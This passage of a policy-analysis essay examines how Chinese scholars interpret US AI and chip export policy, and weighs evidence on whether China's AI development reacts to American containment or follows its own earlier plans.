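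The government withdrew the draft on 13 March. Three days later another part of the Commerce Department invited American companies to form consortia and propose ready-made AI packages for foreign customers. Some consortia would be permanent and cover the whole AI stack, while others would form for a single deal.

In Yao and Li's view, the two initiatives are separate policies that both tend to make Washington the gatekeeper of the world's computing power. In their account, the United States designs the chips, sets the rules and collects the rents, while other countries use its computing power on its terms. They cite the Gulf as a precedent. In 2025 Washington approved the export of the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates accepted security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment, and promised to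 invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI over ten years.

The Gulf deals are good evidence for this reading, but the draft rule is much weaker evidence. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls. Yao and Li report this but still treat the draft as a clue to where policy is heading. Because one bureau wrote the draft and the White House disowned it, it is better evidence of a disagreement inside the government. The export programme could also be ordinary trade promotion, since most governments help their companies sell abroad. But William Kimmitt, the Commerce official responsible for the programme, also gave it a strategic purpose, saying that America's continued leadership in AI depended on exporting it to allies.

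### A Chinese market that stays dependent

Li Yan and Fan Xiaoying of CICIR expected Washington to look for an "optimum" between containing China and keeping a share of its market. Their June 2025 essay for China-US Focus drew on 10,086 public comments about the coming action plan and on a Senate hearing with executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and the chip designer AMD. They wrote that American companies believed chip controls had cost them foreign business and pushed China towards making its own high-end chips. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had warned that if Chinese firms could do all their AI training on Huawei chips, they might then replace American technology around the world.

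Their evidence was mostly what executives had asked for, and companies benefit from persuading officials that more sales would serve the national interest. Even so, their view predicted policy fairly well for a while. In July 2025 the administration approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a powerful chip for running AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted adversaries "addicted to the American technology stack". A week after the approval, as Just Security noted, the administration published an action plan that described denying advanced computing power to adversaries as a matter of national security. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, with a ban on military use, a 50 percent cap on sales and third-party testing.

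Yao and Li think these decisions fit together. They argue that a complete cutoff could speed up Chinese efforts to replace American chips, while limited sales of slightly weaker chips could keep Chinese firms in "a long-term follower position" at lower cost to the United States. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, saw less of a plan in the same month's events. It described the H200 licences and congressional moves to restrict remote access to chips as "mixed signals".

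Lutnick's remark supports Yao and Li. But if refusing to sell chips is containment and selling them is a cheaper kind of containment, no American decision about chips could show that their reading is wrong. Knowing how officials chose the performance limits for the H200 policy would help test it. Yao and Li are right if officials set the limits to keep Chinese labs a fixed distance behind, but the limits may instead be an unplanned compromise reached by haggling with Nvidia and members of Congress.

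The outcome also depends on Beijing. According to the Global Times, Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that Chinese companies had not bought the chips because their government had not let them. Li and Fan described Washington as balancing market share in China against containment, but Chinese officials could block the purchases.

### A stronger base at home

Scholars also think Washington wants to fix American weaknesses. Li and Fan listed electricity, training data and skilled people as the main ones. They cited a figure that nearly 60 percent of leading American AI companies had immigrants among their founders, and so saw American immigration policy as part of the AI contest.

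Xiao Qian (2025), in *Behind America's New AI Policy*, reads the July 2025 action plan mainly as a domestic programme. Xiao finds that the goal is still technological leadership, as it was under Biden, but that the methods are very different. The administration wanted to speed up permits for data centres and power plants, quadruple nuclear power within 25 years, and reduce federal money for states that regulate AI heavily. Xiao traces much of this to the "tech right", a movement of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who favour free markets and dislike diversity programmes. One of them, David Sacks, played a central part in drafting the plan. If Xiao is right, some American AI policy comes from domestic arguments about regulation and culture, and might be much the same if China had no AI industry.

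The same essay also makes Washington look more organised than it is. Xiao describes Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, as a programme the administration launched. Trump announced it at the White House, but it is a private venture led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Xiao also lists spending by Meta and Microsoft as part of the same national effort. Trump encouraged these investments, but the companies also wanted to serve their customers and beat their rivals, and they might well have built the data centres under another president.

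On 24 November 2025, Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to combine government scientific data, the national laboratories' computers and automated experimental facilities in one platform for research on problems such as nuclear fusion and new materials. American officials compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li Yan (2025) rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Li points out that the Manhattan Project was secret and had a single wartime goal, whereas technology, money and talent now cross borders and no country can monopolise an important technology. The bomb's designers also had to solve a specific set of physical and engineering problems, while AI advances through repeated work on data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from use across many parts of society. Li adds that Chinese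 developers have improved their algorithms despite the chip restrictions, so the next discoveries may not come from a central platform with huge computers.

Li also sees three practical constraints:

- **Money.** The mission needs steady funding for years, but the administration has cut federal research spending and Trump's time in office is limited.
- **Electricity.** Officials hope AI will help solve energy problems, but training models and running automated laboratories takes a lot of power, and the American grid is old.
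- **Cooperation.** Government agencies, national laboratories, universities and technology companies would have to share data and intellectual property that they normally guard.

Even so, Li thinks Washington launched the mission because of China, after realising that chip restrictions and the growth of America's largest technology companies were not enough. Li gives little support for this. Li says that the order names no country, then writes that Washington acknowledges in it that American science lags behind China's, and it is hard to see how both can be true.

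Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026), at Fudan's CGAIG, accept the comparison that Li rejects. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, they call the mission a nationwide mobilisation "comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project" in policy intensity and organisational scale. The two readings are partly compatible, because Xin and colleagues consider how hard the United States is trying, while Li considers whether the method suits AI. They differ more over how far American institutions will work together. Xin and colleagues describe an attempt to join data, computing power, talent and institutions into one research system, but Li doubts that the owners of these resources will cooperate. Li's view is easier to test, because anyone can follow research budgets, power supplies and data-sharing agreements over the next few years.

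### Limits on what others can learn from American models

Xiao's April 2026 essay on distillation starts with a technical dispute and ends by describing something close to containment. Xiao treats distillation as a common way to cut costs. The law on it is unclear, and American companies have used similar methods on one another. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet began to coordinate against it, soon after Washington had started its push to export the full stack. American officials and companies argued that others could misuse distilled models for cyber operations, disinformation or military purposes. Xiao writes that this turned a question about efficiency into one about national security.

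Xiao sees this as part of a wider change in American AI policy. Washington used to worry mainly about safety, including ethical risks and harm from algorithms, but now worries more about strategic competition and control of technology. Xiao fears that countries with leading systems will use security rules to keep their advantage. Poorer countries would then have to join an ecosystem dominated by a few foreign companies and accept its rules, or spend years building their own. The essay ends by warning that security narratives could become "tools of exclusion", though it never uses the word "containment".

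The argument is weakest on the companies' motives. Xiao's only evidence linking their coordination to the government's export plans is the timing, and the companies had a simpler reason to act. A competitor that distils a model gets much of its ability without paying most of the development cost, and American developers' terms of service generally forbid this whatever the customer's nationality. Xiao also doesn't say whether the House committee's accusations against China are true, or how much distillation Chinese labs have done. If those labs have copied American models on a large scale, the companies have a real grievance, even if it also suits Washington.

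As Xiao expected, the dispute between companies became a dispute between governments when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in September.

But Beijing also treats AI business as a security matter. By the end of April 2026, the month Xiao's essay first appeared, China had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus (Gordon 2026, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). Manus makes a general-purpose AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks by itself. Under Chinese rules, a foreign buyer must file for a security review before taking control of a company in important information technology or other key technologies, and Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* places Manus in that group. Xiao describes the merging of commerce and security as a change in America, but the Manus decision suggests that Chinese regulators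 think in much the same way. An American could just as easily describe the decision as exclusion in the name of security.

### Is there one strategy?

Some scholars see all these policies as parts of a single plan. *U.S. Economic and Trade Policy Toward China in the "Trump 2.0" Era* (Gao, Wang and Wang, 2026) argues that tariffs, technology controls and the restructuring of supply chains form "a coherent strategy of competitive rebalancing". Gao Dan and Wang Dong are at Peking University, and Wang Shuang is a doctoral student at Fudan.

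Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks Washington's aims are coherent but its conduct is much less so. In *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, a 2026 interview published by The Carter Center, Sun says the Trump administration's National Security Strategy, released a few months earlier, makes economic security the organising principle of competition with China. On this reading, the main contest is over who controls the industrial and technological foundations of power. Sun reports that some Chinese scholars conclude Washington has narrowed the competition to this contest and a few flashpoints, without turning it into an all-round ideological struggle.

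Sun does not treat the document as a reliable guide to what Trump will do next. It said that the Middle East would no longer dominate American foreign policy, but war in Iran then showed how quickly a crisis could upset that assumption. Sun says that presidential instinct, crises and the chance of a bargain can change policy very quickly under Trump. In September 2025, Da Wei, who directs Sun's centre, said in China-US Focus' *Interview with Da Wei* (2025) that domestic politics and wider global concerns were taking over the American agenda, and that Trump's Indo-Pacific strategy seemed to be losing substance.

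Wang Jisi of Peking University had already expected technology to become more central to the competition. He gave an interview to *Contemporary American Review*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published in April 2025, according to Pekingnology's *Wang Jisi on U.S. society, foreign policy, & China-U.S. relations*. In a translator's summary on the newsletter csloh, Wang expects competition under Trump to focus more on trade, finance and technology, and less on human rights, ideology or traditional security, though he expects Trump to still use those issues as bargaining tools.

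Wang has since distinguished between the president and the rest of the government. In December 2025, after Trump and Xi met in Busan, Wang was cautiously optimistic because of the two leaders' personal ties but worried about deep-seated hostility to China in American institutions, according to China-US Focus' *Optimism and Realities in U.S.-China Relations* (2025). If Wang is right, Chinese observers can infer little from a friendly summit about what Congress or the Commerce Department will do the following month.

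### Who in Washington wants what?

In an August 2026 interview, Cai gave the fullest account of American disagreements, but warned that none of the groups involved holds a fixed position and that sorting departments into hawks and doves is too simple.

| Group | What it wants or fears, according to Cai |
|---|---|
| Republicans | Fear that early, heavy regulation would slow American companies and let China win |
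| Democrats | Fear that job losses, discrimination and privacy abuses would turn the public against AI and weaken innovation later |
| Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Focus on unlikely but grave dangers, especially help for China's military, and tend to restrict early |
| Treasury | Asks whether American money helps China develop sensitive technology, and whether sanctions would hurt ordinary business |
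| Commerce Department | Fears helping China with loose controls, and losing markets with tight ones |
| State Department | Asks whether allies will follow, and what America can offer other countries |
| Nvidia | Wants controls on only the most advanced chips |
| Anthropic | Wants strict chip controls and action against distillation |
| Meta | Prefers open models, and its head, Mark Zuckerberg, argues against banning Chinese ones |
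| Startups and their investors | Want rules only for clearly risky uses, since small companies can't afford more |

Cai adds that Americans sometimes talk about China to win arguments at home. In a dispute over a data centre in Utah, local opponents were accused of links to China, but the accusation turned out to have no evidence behind it. In Cai's view, the talk of national security hid a local conflict of interests. Chinese analysts who collect hostile American statements as evidence of a national strategy should probably discount some of them for this reason.

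Cai finds "a very stable consensus" among Americans that China is their most important rival in AI, and argues that they disagree only about how to compete and at what cost. Both parties' policies support this. There are dissenters, such as the AI scholar Gary Marcus, who wants Washington to stop treating AI as a zero-sum game, but Cai is right that Marcus speaks for neither the industry nor the government. However, the consensus is too broad to help predict which side will win a policy dispute. It includes both Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, and members of Congress who want to stop those sales.

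### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A new Commerce Department rule provided a test of these readings on 16 November 2026. The department had long banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in foreign data centres. Suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* (SI is short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI). Exporters also need licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

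Yao and Li had described the gap in March. They cited media reports that firms such as Megaspeed bought chips through subsidiaries in Malaysia, put them in local data centres and leased the computing power to customers abroad. They doubted that tracking devices could stop this, because a chip can stay in Malaysia while someone in another country uses it. The new rule acts earlier, by making it harder for the data centre to get chips.

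The next day, Chen Hong of East China Normal University in Shanghai said in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* that Washington was turning its domestic export controls into control over the world's digital infrastructure. Chen also noted that the rule exempts eligible American companies while placing stricter limits on others, and took this as a sign that commercial interests mattered as well as security. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), the economist Haishi Li of Hong Kong University said that the rule would raise costs for Chinese AI firms.

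Chen called the rule hasty and blamed both "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles", a more surprising explanation in a state newspaper than an American plot would be. American evidence largely supports Chen's account. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said it was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the controversy over Huang had driven the rule.

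John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race". He also called China "our foremost enemy". The House had passed a bill on remote access in January, long before anyone was asking about Huang. The scandal probably explains why the rule came out that week, but officials had something like it ready to consider because they wanted the US to lead.

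The episode also supports Cai's warning about hawks and doves. Treasury, which an outsider might expect to protect business, pushed for the restriction, and Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump said he understood both sides and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. He left the same day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. Cai's account covers parties, departments and companies but does not treat the president separately, even though his wish for good relations with Beijing apparently mattered to at least one cabinet secretary.

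## Do they say China is reacting to containment?

Many Chinese scholars call American technology policy containment, but they don't all think it explains what China does. A writer who says that China is "reacting" may mean any of four things:

- American pressure is the reason China develops advanced AI at all.
- It makes China move faster.
- It changes the route China takes, for example towards home-made chips or openly released models.
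- It changes only how Chinese officials justify the effort in public.

Suppose Washington lifted every restriction and Beijing trusted it never to bring them back. If American pressure were China's whole reason for developing AI, China would lose interest. If the pressure affected only speed, the work would continue more slowly. If it affected the route, Chinese companies would go back to buying American chips. If it affected only the justification, officials would justify the same work differently. Evidence for one of these claims may be useless for judging the others. For example, Huawei making its own AI chips because it can't buy American ones tells us about China's route, but not whether China would want AI without American pressure.

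### A cycle of restriction and self-strengthening

In mid-October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from their systems. Around the same time, Robert Rubin, a former treasury secretary, told a conference in Shanghai that the US and China should put aside their distrust and learn from Cold War arms control. A Fudan professor contrasted the two events in an essay for the Global Times. The newspaper describes the writer as the director of Fudan's International Research Institute of Global Cyberspace Governance. The Fudan Development Institute listed Shen Yi as director when the centre opened, so the writer is Shen, assuming Shen still has the job.

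Shen argues that Washington treats any narrowing of its lead as harm to its security, and therefore restricts China. When China's interests "face tangible constraints", Shen writes, it "will inevitably strengthen its capacity for independent innovation and self-defense". Washington may then see this as a new threat and add restrictions. Shen attributes Washington's part in this cycle to "hegemonic anxiety".

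This claim is about how fast China develops AI and, because Shen writes of independent innovation, how it does so. It doesn't explain why China wanted AI. Shen also writes that China "will not relinquish its right to develop advanced technologies", which suggests that China already aimed to develop them before the restrictions.

A cycle like this has no natural starting point. Shen starts with an American restriction, so everything China does afterwards appears as a response. An American official could start with the targets China set in 2015 for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment and describe the restrictions as the response. Shen doesn't consider whether anything China did gave Washington a reason to worry.

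Shen has also become gloomier. In 2022 Shen and Mo suggested that Washington might drop its restrictions once China had caught up. In the new essay, catching up provokes Washington to add more.

Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, described a similar cycle after the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, met Chinese experts in Tokyo. Kulacki argued that American restrictions had failed to slow Chinese technology since the 1989 sanctions, and that the Tokyo conversations suggested the same was happening in AI.

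That conclusion is Kulacki's own. The one Chinese participant whose views Kulacki reported in detail, an AI expert at a leading university, gave a mostly commercial explanation that does not depend on American restrictions. Hundreds of small and medium-sized companies compete to sell models and robots with immediate uses, because they need the revenue to grow. The largest Chinese companies also pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across the range of tasks humans can do, but the expert said that this idea does not drive party policy. Kulacki also acknowledged that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without the restrictions.

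### What Chinese journals said about decoupling

Hoyle (2021) draws on a wider sample in *Mind the Gap*, a June 2021 report for a research centre at Victoria University of Wellington. Hoyle searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, for terms such as "Sino-US decoupling" and "Sino-US trade war", then chose articles by relevance and by how often people had cited and opened them. The report gives no sample size, but its reference list has 29 Chinese-language works, most from 2017 to 2020.

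Hoyle found a strong consensus that the United States had started decoupling to contain China. Many of the scholars thought the policy would backfire. Wang Da and Li Zheng wrote in 2020 that it had made China more determined to speed up its own innovation and stop depending on others for core technologies. Zheng Yu expected it to hurt some Chinese companies at first but help China replace imports in the long run. Li Wei thought it might also lead the Chinese state to take a larger role in China's effort to catch up.

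These claims are about speed and route, and about technology in general. The articles were written before the October 2022 chip controls and mention AI only in passing. Hoyle's search terms also favoured the reactive account, because a search for articles about a trade war will find discussions of what America is doing to China but mostly miss economists' explanations of why Chinese manufacturers want AI.

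Hoyle finds that before the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese authors often used "decoupling" approvingly, to mean that emerging economies could keep growing when rich ones slumped. This suggests that some Chinese economists already saw advantages in depending less on America before Washington threatened to cut China off.

### China's own aims

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University explains China's approach to AGI without giving American pressure as a cause. In the CISS collection by Xiao and colleagues, Lu contrasts an American "model-centric path", in which a few large companies concentrate money and computing power on ever more capable models, with a Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path". On the Chinese path, the state builds computing networks, opens industries and public services to AI, and coordinates its departments, so that AI spreads through the economy without depending on a single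 breakthrough. Lu notes that Chinese strategy documents don't use the term AGI.

Lu traces this path to the AI plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017, and follows it up to a January 2026 policy on AI in manufacturing. In Lu's view, each country made a rational choice given its institutions, its stage of development and its goals. Lu does mention export controls, but as part of America's strategy for staying ahead. Lu certainly knows about the pressure, because Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, described an American policy that puts national security first and has made sanctions more systematic. (The co-author is Cai Yue of Tongji, not Cai Cuihong.)

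The wording of the 2017 plan only partly supports Lu. DigiChina's full translation, *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), includes "remain oriented toward application" among the plan's four basic principles. But the first principle was "Technology-Led", and under it the State Council called for breakthroughs at the frontier and a "first-mover advantage". Many of the application policies that Lu cites date from 2022 to 2025, when the chip controls were tightening. A country short of the best chips has a good reason to spread AI widely instead of concentrating on the largest model. Chinese officials were already interested in applications in 2017, so the 2022 controls can't have created that interest, but they may have strengthened it.

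Other authors give a simpler reason for wanting AI. Xiao Qian writes in the same collection that "no major power wants to fall behind." Shen Yujing and Dong Jimeng (2026), of Renmin University's Chongyang Institute, go further in *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* ("The gap in frontier models is only 2.7%"), arguing that a country's place in future global competition depends directly on whether it seizes the opportunity of AI. This motive is a reaction to other countries, but not to containment. It would be just as strong if Washington sold China every chip it wanted and American companies still built the best models.

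Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing about the armed forces, says that China and the United States "both seek to use new technological possibilities to produce changes advantageous to themselves". Because neither just wants to preserve the status quo, Qi says, they are not simply in a security dilemma, a common explanation for arms races. In the simplest version of that dilemma, both states only want to be safe, but the steps each takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe, so both arm further.

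Self-defence alone can't explain this. If Chinese commanders wanted only to protect themselves from American AI, they would try to cancel out any American advantage and wouldn't need one of their own. Qi also mentions Xi Jinping's goals for the Chinese armed forces, which are to modernise by 2035 and become world-class by mid-century. Qi still thinks each side's deployments push the other to spend more, so the desire for advantage adds to the reactive motive rather than replacing it. The remark is fairly safe to publish because Qi applies it to both countries and never says which changes China wants. But Qi didn't need to make it just to repeat that China does not seek an AI arms race.

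### "Not automatic"

A forcing effect occurs when outside pressure pushes a country to innovate faster than it otherwise would. In the August 2026 interview, the Chinese news site Guancha.cn asked Cai Cuihong of Fudan whether further American restrictions might make China's AI industry stronger. Cai answered that a forcing effect was possible but "not automatic".

Cai expects costs to rise first. In the medium term, companies have a reason to find substitutes for American products, and in the long term the technology ecosystem may change. Chinese AI might make a leap only after a drawn-out process, and only if China advances in frontier technology, basic research, industrial use and its global ecosystem at the same time. Cai warns that the pressure may entrench the gap if China duplicates projects or settles for poor substitutes. For example, if ten Chinese cities each built a data centre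 with weak chips and few customers, China would spend a great deal of money without getting closer to the American frontier.

This sequence helps explain why people disagree about whether the controls work. Someone who looks at Chinese companies' costs after a year may see a success, while someone who counts Chinese chip suppliers after ten may see a failure. But Cai gives no dates for the stages, so the prediction is hard to prove wrong.

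Cai also argues that if Washington restricts Chinese models, it may turn a race to catch up with closed American models into a contest over a worldwide ecosystem of open ones. Cai believes Washington fears this outcome most.

Four months earlier, Cai had explained China's approach differently. Interviewed by the student journalist Terry Wu in *AI and New Geopolitics* (Wu, 2026), Cai stressed the Chinese state's ability to align industrial policy with infrastructure, and its wish for both growth and stability. The two answers are compatible, but Wu asked how political systems shape each country's approach to AI, whereas Guancha.cn asked about American pressure. In an academic article on great-power competition, Cai also treated China as a country with aims of its own, urging it to take the initiative, improve its technical ability and accumulate lasting advantages.

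None of these authors says that American pressure is why China develops AI at all. They differ mainly over speed and route:

| What American pressure might explain | Who says it does | Who gives another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Why China develops AI | None of them | Lu: national development; Shen and Dong: a country's place in the world |
| How fast it moves | Shen Yi; several authors in Hoyle's survey; Cai, under conditions | Kulacki's Chinese expert: commercial competition |
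| What route it takes | Shen Yi; several authors in Hoyle's survey; Cai | Lu: institutions and stage of development |
| Only how officials justify it | None of them | Not applicable |

### What came before the controls?

China's push for self-sufficiency in chips began before the 2022 American controls, although a reader of Shen's essay might conclude that American restrictions started it. China called for self-sufficiency in a 2006 science plan, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In September 2015 it set detailed targets for Chinese firms, which were supposed to supply half the equipment for some older types of chip by 2020 and make the most advanced chip-printing machines by 2030.

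Plans for AI soon followed. In May 2016 officials issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* to "cultivate new momentum for economic development" (translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (roughly $150 billion). The council's reasons included that developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy, that China needed a new source of growth, and that AI could help with an ageing population, public services and social stability. The council admitted that China lagged in high-end chips but did not blame foreign restrictions.

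However, the United States was already restricting some technology by 2017. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese institutions, including the National University of Defense Technology, on a restricted list. It alleged that two of their supercomputers had been involved in "nuclear explosive activities", according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. One of the two, Tianhe-2, was then the fastest in the world. Later that year, Intel confirmed that Washington had refused it permission to sell its best server processors for certain Chinese supercomputers, according to The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015).

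Chinese policy had responded to foreign pressure even earlier. Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025) divides Chinese chip policy into four stages: early development under American restrictions, reliance on imports after the reforms of 1979, a turn to self-reliance after geopolitical incidents in 1999, and a faster push from 2018. On this account, friction with foreign powers had already influenced the chip targets of 2006 and 2015.

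China published its AI plan in 2017, so the US export controls of 2022 didn't start its AI effort. The plan can't show what China would have done without US restrictions, but it makes it unlikely that American pressure was the main cause. The US export refusals of 2015 affected a handful of supercomputers, while the State Council planned to use AI in hospitals, courts, farms and city management, which would have appealed to Chinese officials anyway.

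At a study session on 31 October 2018, Xi told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", a well-known instruction quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). It is less useful as evidence because the 2017 plan already included the goal of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". Xi could still have been reacting to Washington's decision, half a year earlier, to stop American firms from selling chips to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

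### Did pressure make China faster?

The cutoff of ZTE in April 2018 is the best evidence that American pressure changed Chinese behaviour. CSIS found that it made a "massive impression" on political and business leaders. In 2019 the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory began removing American technology from its supply chain, and more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full-time. No significant American export controls applied to the company at the time, but its managers expected them and were preparing.

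But China's desire to move faster doesn't prove that US controls sped it up. CSIS found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese makers of chip equipment grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly since 2021. China also advanced quickly in solar cells and electric cars, which the United States did not restrict, so progress in a restricted field is weak evidence that the restrictions caused it. Some early controls clearly set back Chinese work on memory chips and smartphone processors.

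Other CSIS analysts give the controls more credit for speeding up China's progress. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" a long-standing drive for self-reliance, mainly by prompting Chinese firms to use domestic equipment. Both findings could be right, since controls can send new customers to Chinese suppliers while cutting those suppliers off from foreign parts and expertise. This would fit Cai's view that pressure raises costs and encourages substitution without guaranteeing a leap.

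Caixin Global reports that revenue grew 156 percent in Chinese chip design and 144 percent in chip manufacturing between 2018 and 2024. This may be evidence of a forcing effect, but we would need to compare it with growth before 2018 to know.

A longer series of patent data helps a little. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to earlier scientific papers that used the same technical phrases. Papers produced in China accounted for 1 percent of these links in 2000 and 26 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 percent. China passed the United States in 2021. By 2025 it was also ahead in the science behind patents on AI and semiconductors, though not in high-performance computing.

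Most of this shift therefore came before October 2022. A shared phrase doesn't prove that an inventor read a particular paper, and the shift could have sped up after 2018 for political reasons. But Chinese inventors were drawing more of their ideas from Chinese research whether or not Washington restricted chips, so some of the self-reliance that authors attribute to containment may come from a larger and better scientific community.

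Some Chinese authors attribute China's success in chips mostly to Chinese policy. He Pengyu, a postdoctoral researcher at Peking University, wrote in January 2025 that catching up was only a matter of time, as long as China stayed politically independent and supported both traditional and advanced chips (He 2025, in translation, *Why China Is Winning the Chip War*).

### Why did Chinese developers choose open models?

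Chinese companies have released the weights of many models (the numbers a model learns in training), so programmers can run them on their own computers. A country worried about losing access to foreign technology has reason to favor such models. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of a response to American containment on GitHub, a large site for sharing code. They counted how often programmers copied projects related to language models in the weeks around four American policy decisions between August 2022 and December 2024.

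After these decisions, the programmers they counted as Chinese made 0.143 more copies of each project per week, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, while those they counted as American made 0.012 more per week. The two groups diverged most around the chip controls. Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into methods that save computing power after 2022.

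The result fits the reactive account of China's route, but the measurement is crude. Jin and colleagues assigned programmers to countries by the time of day they copied a project, counting every copy made up to a certain hour as Chinese and every later one as American. Programmers in Berlin or Bangalore were therefore counted as one or the other. Copying a project is also different from releasing a model, so the data can't explain why Alibaba or DeepSeek gave their models away.

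Other explanations for China's open-source AI don't depend on American pressure. Jin and colleagues report that both governments had encouraged open-source AI before the chip controls, and the State Council made "Open-Source and Open" a basic principle of its 2017 plan. Chinese companies also copy one another. Baidu had kept its models closed but has since begun releasing their weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's success gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to open their models if they wanted developers to use them. The commentator Wang Yuanfeng writes in Huanqiu, the Chinese-language counterpart of the Global Times, that China chose open source to lower the barriers for other industries, while American companies keep models closed to protect their profits.

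### How to separate reaction from prior intent

The best evidence of a reaction would be a target or budget that officials changed soon after a restriction, with a record of their reasons. China Brief's *Chokepoint Consortium* describes something close to this. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in Vancouver. The following April, China's National Natural Science Foundation used its emergency programme to call for studies of "chokepoint" technologies, which a foreign government could cut off. Six lead scholars won grants, and according to a summary of one project, a confidential report reached Vice Premier Liu He. The foundation was clearly responding to American pressure, but officials were already carrying out some of the reforms that the scholars recommended, so it is hard to say how much was new.

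Researchers could also compare fields that Washington restricted with similar ones it left alone, as CSIS did with solar cells. If Chinese spending jumped only in the restricted fields, that would support the view that China is reacting to containment. The comparison is imperfect, because Washington chooses fields that both countries already consider important, and Beijing would probably spend more on those even without restrictions.

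A third test is how China responds when Washington relaxes a restriction. The Trump administration did something like this when it reopened sales of some Nvidia chips, and Beijing, by Lutnick's account, kept Chinese companies from buying them. That refusal fits a prior wish for self-reliance, since China should have welcomed the offer if it made its own chips only because it couldn't buy foreign ones. It also fits a lasting reaction to earlier controls, since a customer whose supplier has cut them off once may refuse to depend on that supplier again. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) adds that Chinese policymakers still have reasons to invest further in a self-reliant chip supply chain. Relaxation would be a better test if Washington could credibly promise not to reverse it, but no administration can make that promise for the next one.

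### Why authors may prefer the reactive version

Describing China as reacting to containment puts the blame on Washington. Hoyle warned that the articles surveyed came from within the "permission space" of Chinese academia, and found that their authors seldom examined China's own conduct critically. Some also recommended "active defence", a strategy of attracting international support for China. For them, describing China as the party that responds would be both analysis and useful advice.

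The claim that restrictions only make China stronger is also a good argument to put to Americans, because if it is true, even those who want to stay ahead should oppose restrictions. Shen's essay appeared in English, and the word "inevitably" makes the argument more persuasive. Cai's answer was published on a Chinese site for readers who might otherwise assume that American pressure would be enough to make China stronger. It is more believable because it doesn't claim that this happens automatically.

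Research money may matter a little. The lead chokepoint project received 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) and each smaller one received 160,000. The grants were modest and went to scholars of innovation, but they offered a route to senior officials. Scholars who want such access have a reason to study problems that Americans cause.

Chinese scholars also have reasons to prefer an account based on China's own aims. They can then credit Chinese success to the party's planning rather than to American mistakes. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* finds that the Chinese debate on chips is more about how well Chinese policies work than about whether the United States can slow China. Scholars who join that debate will naturally write about Chinese choices. Lu's chapter also came out soon after the May summit, when comparing two rational national paths was more diplomatic than complaining about chip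 controls.

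## Do they accept that there is a race, and who do they think is ahead?

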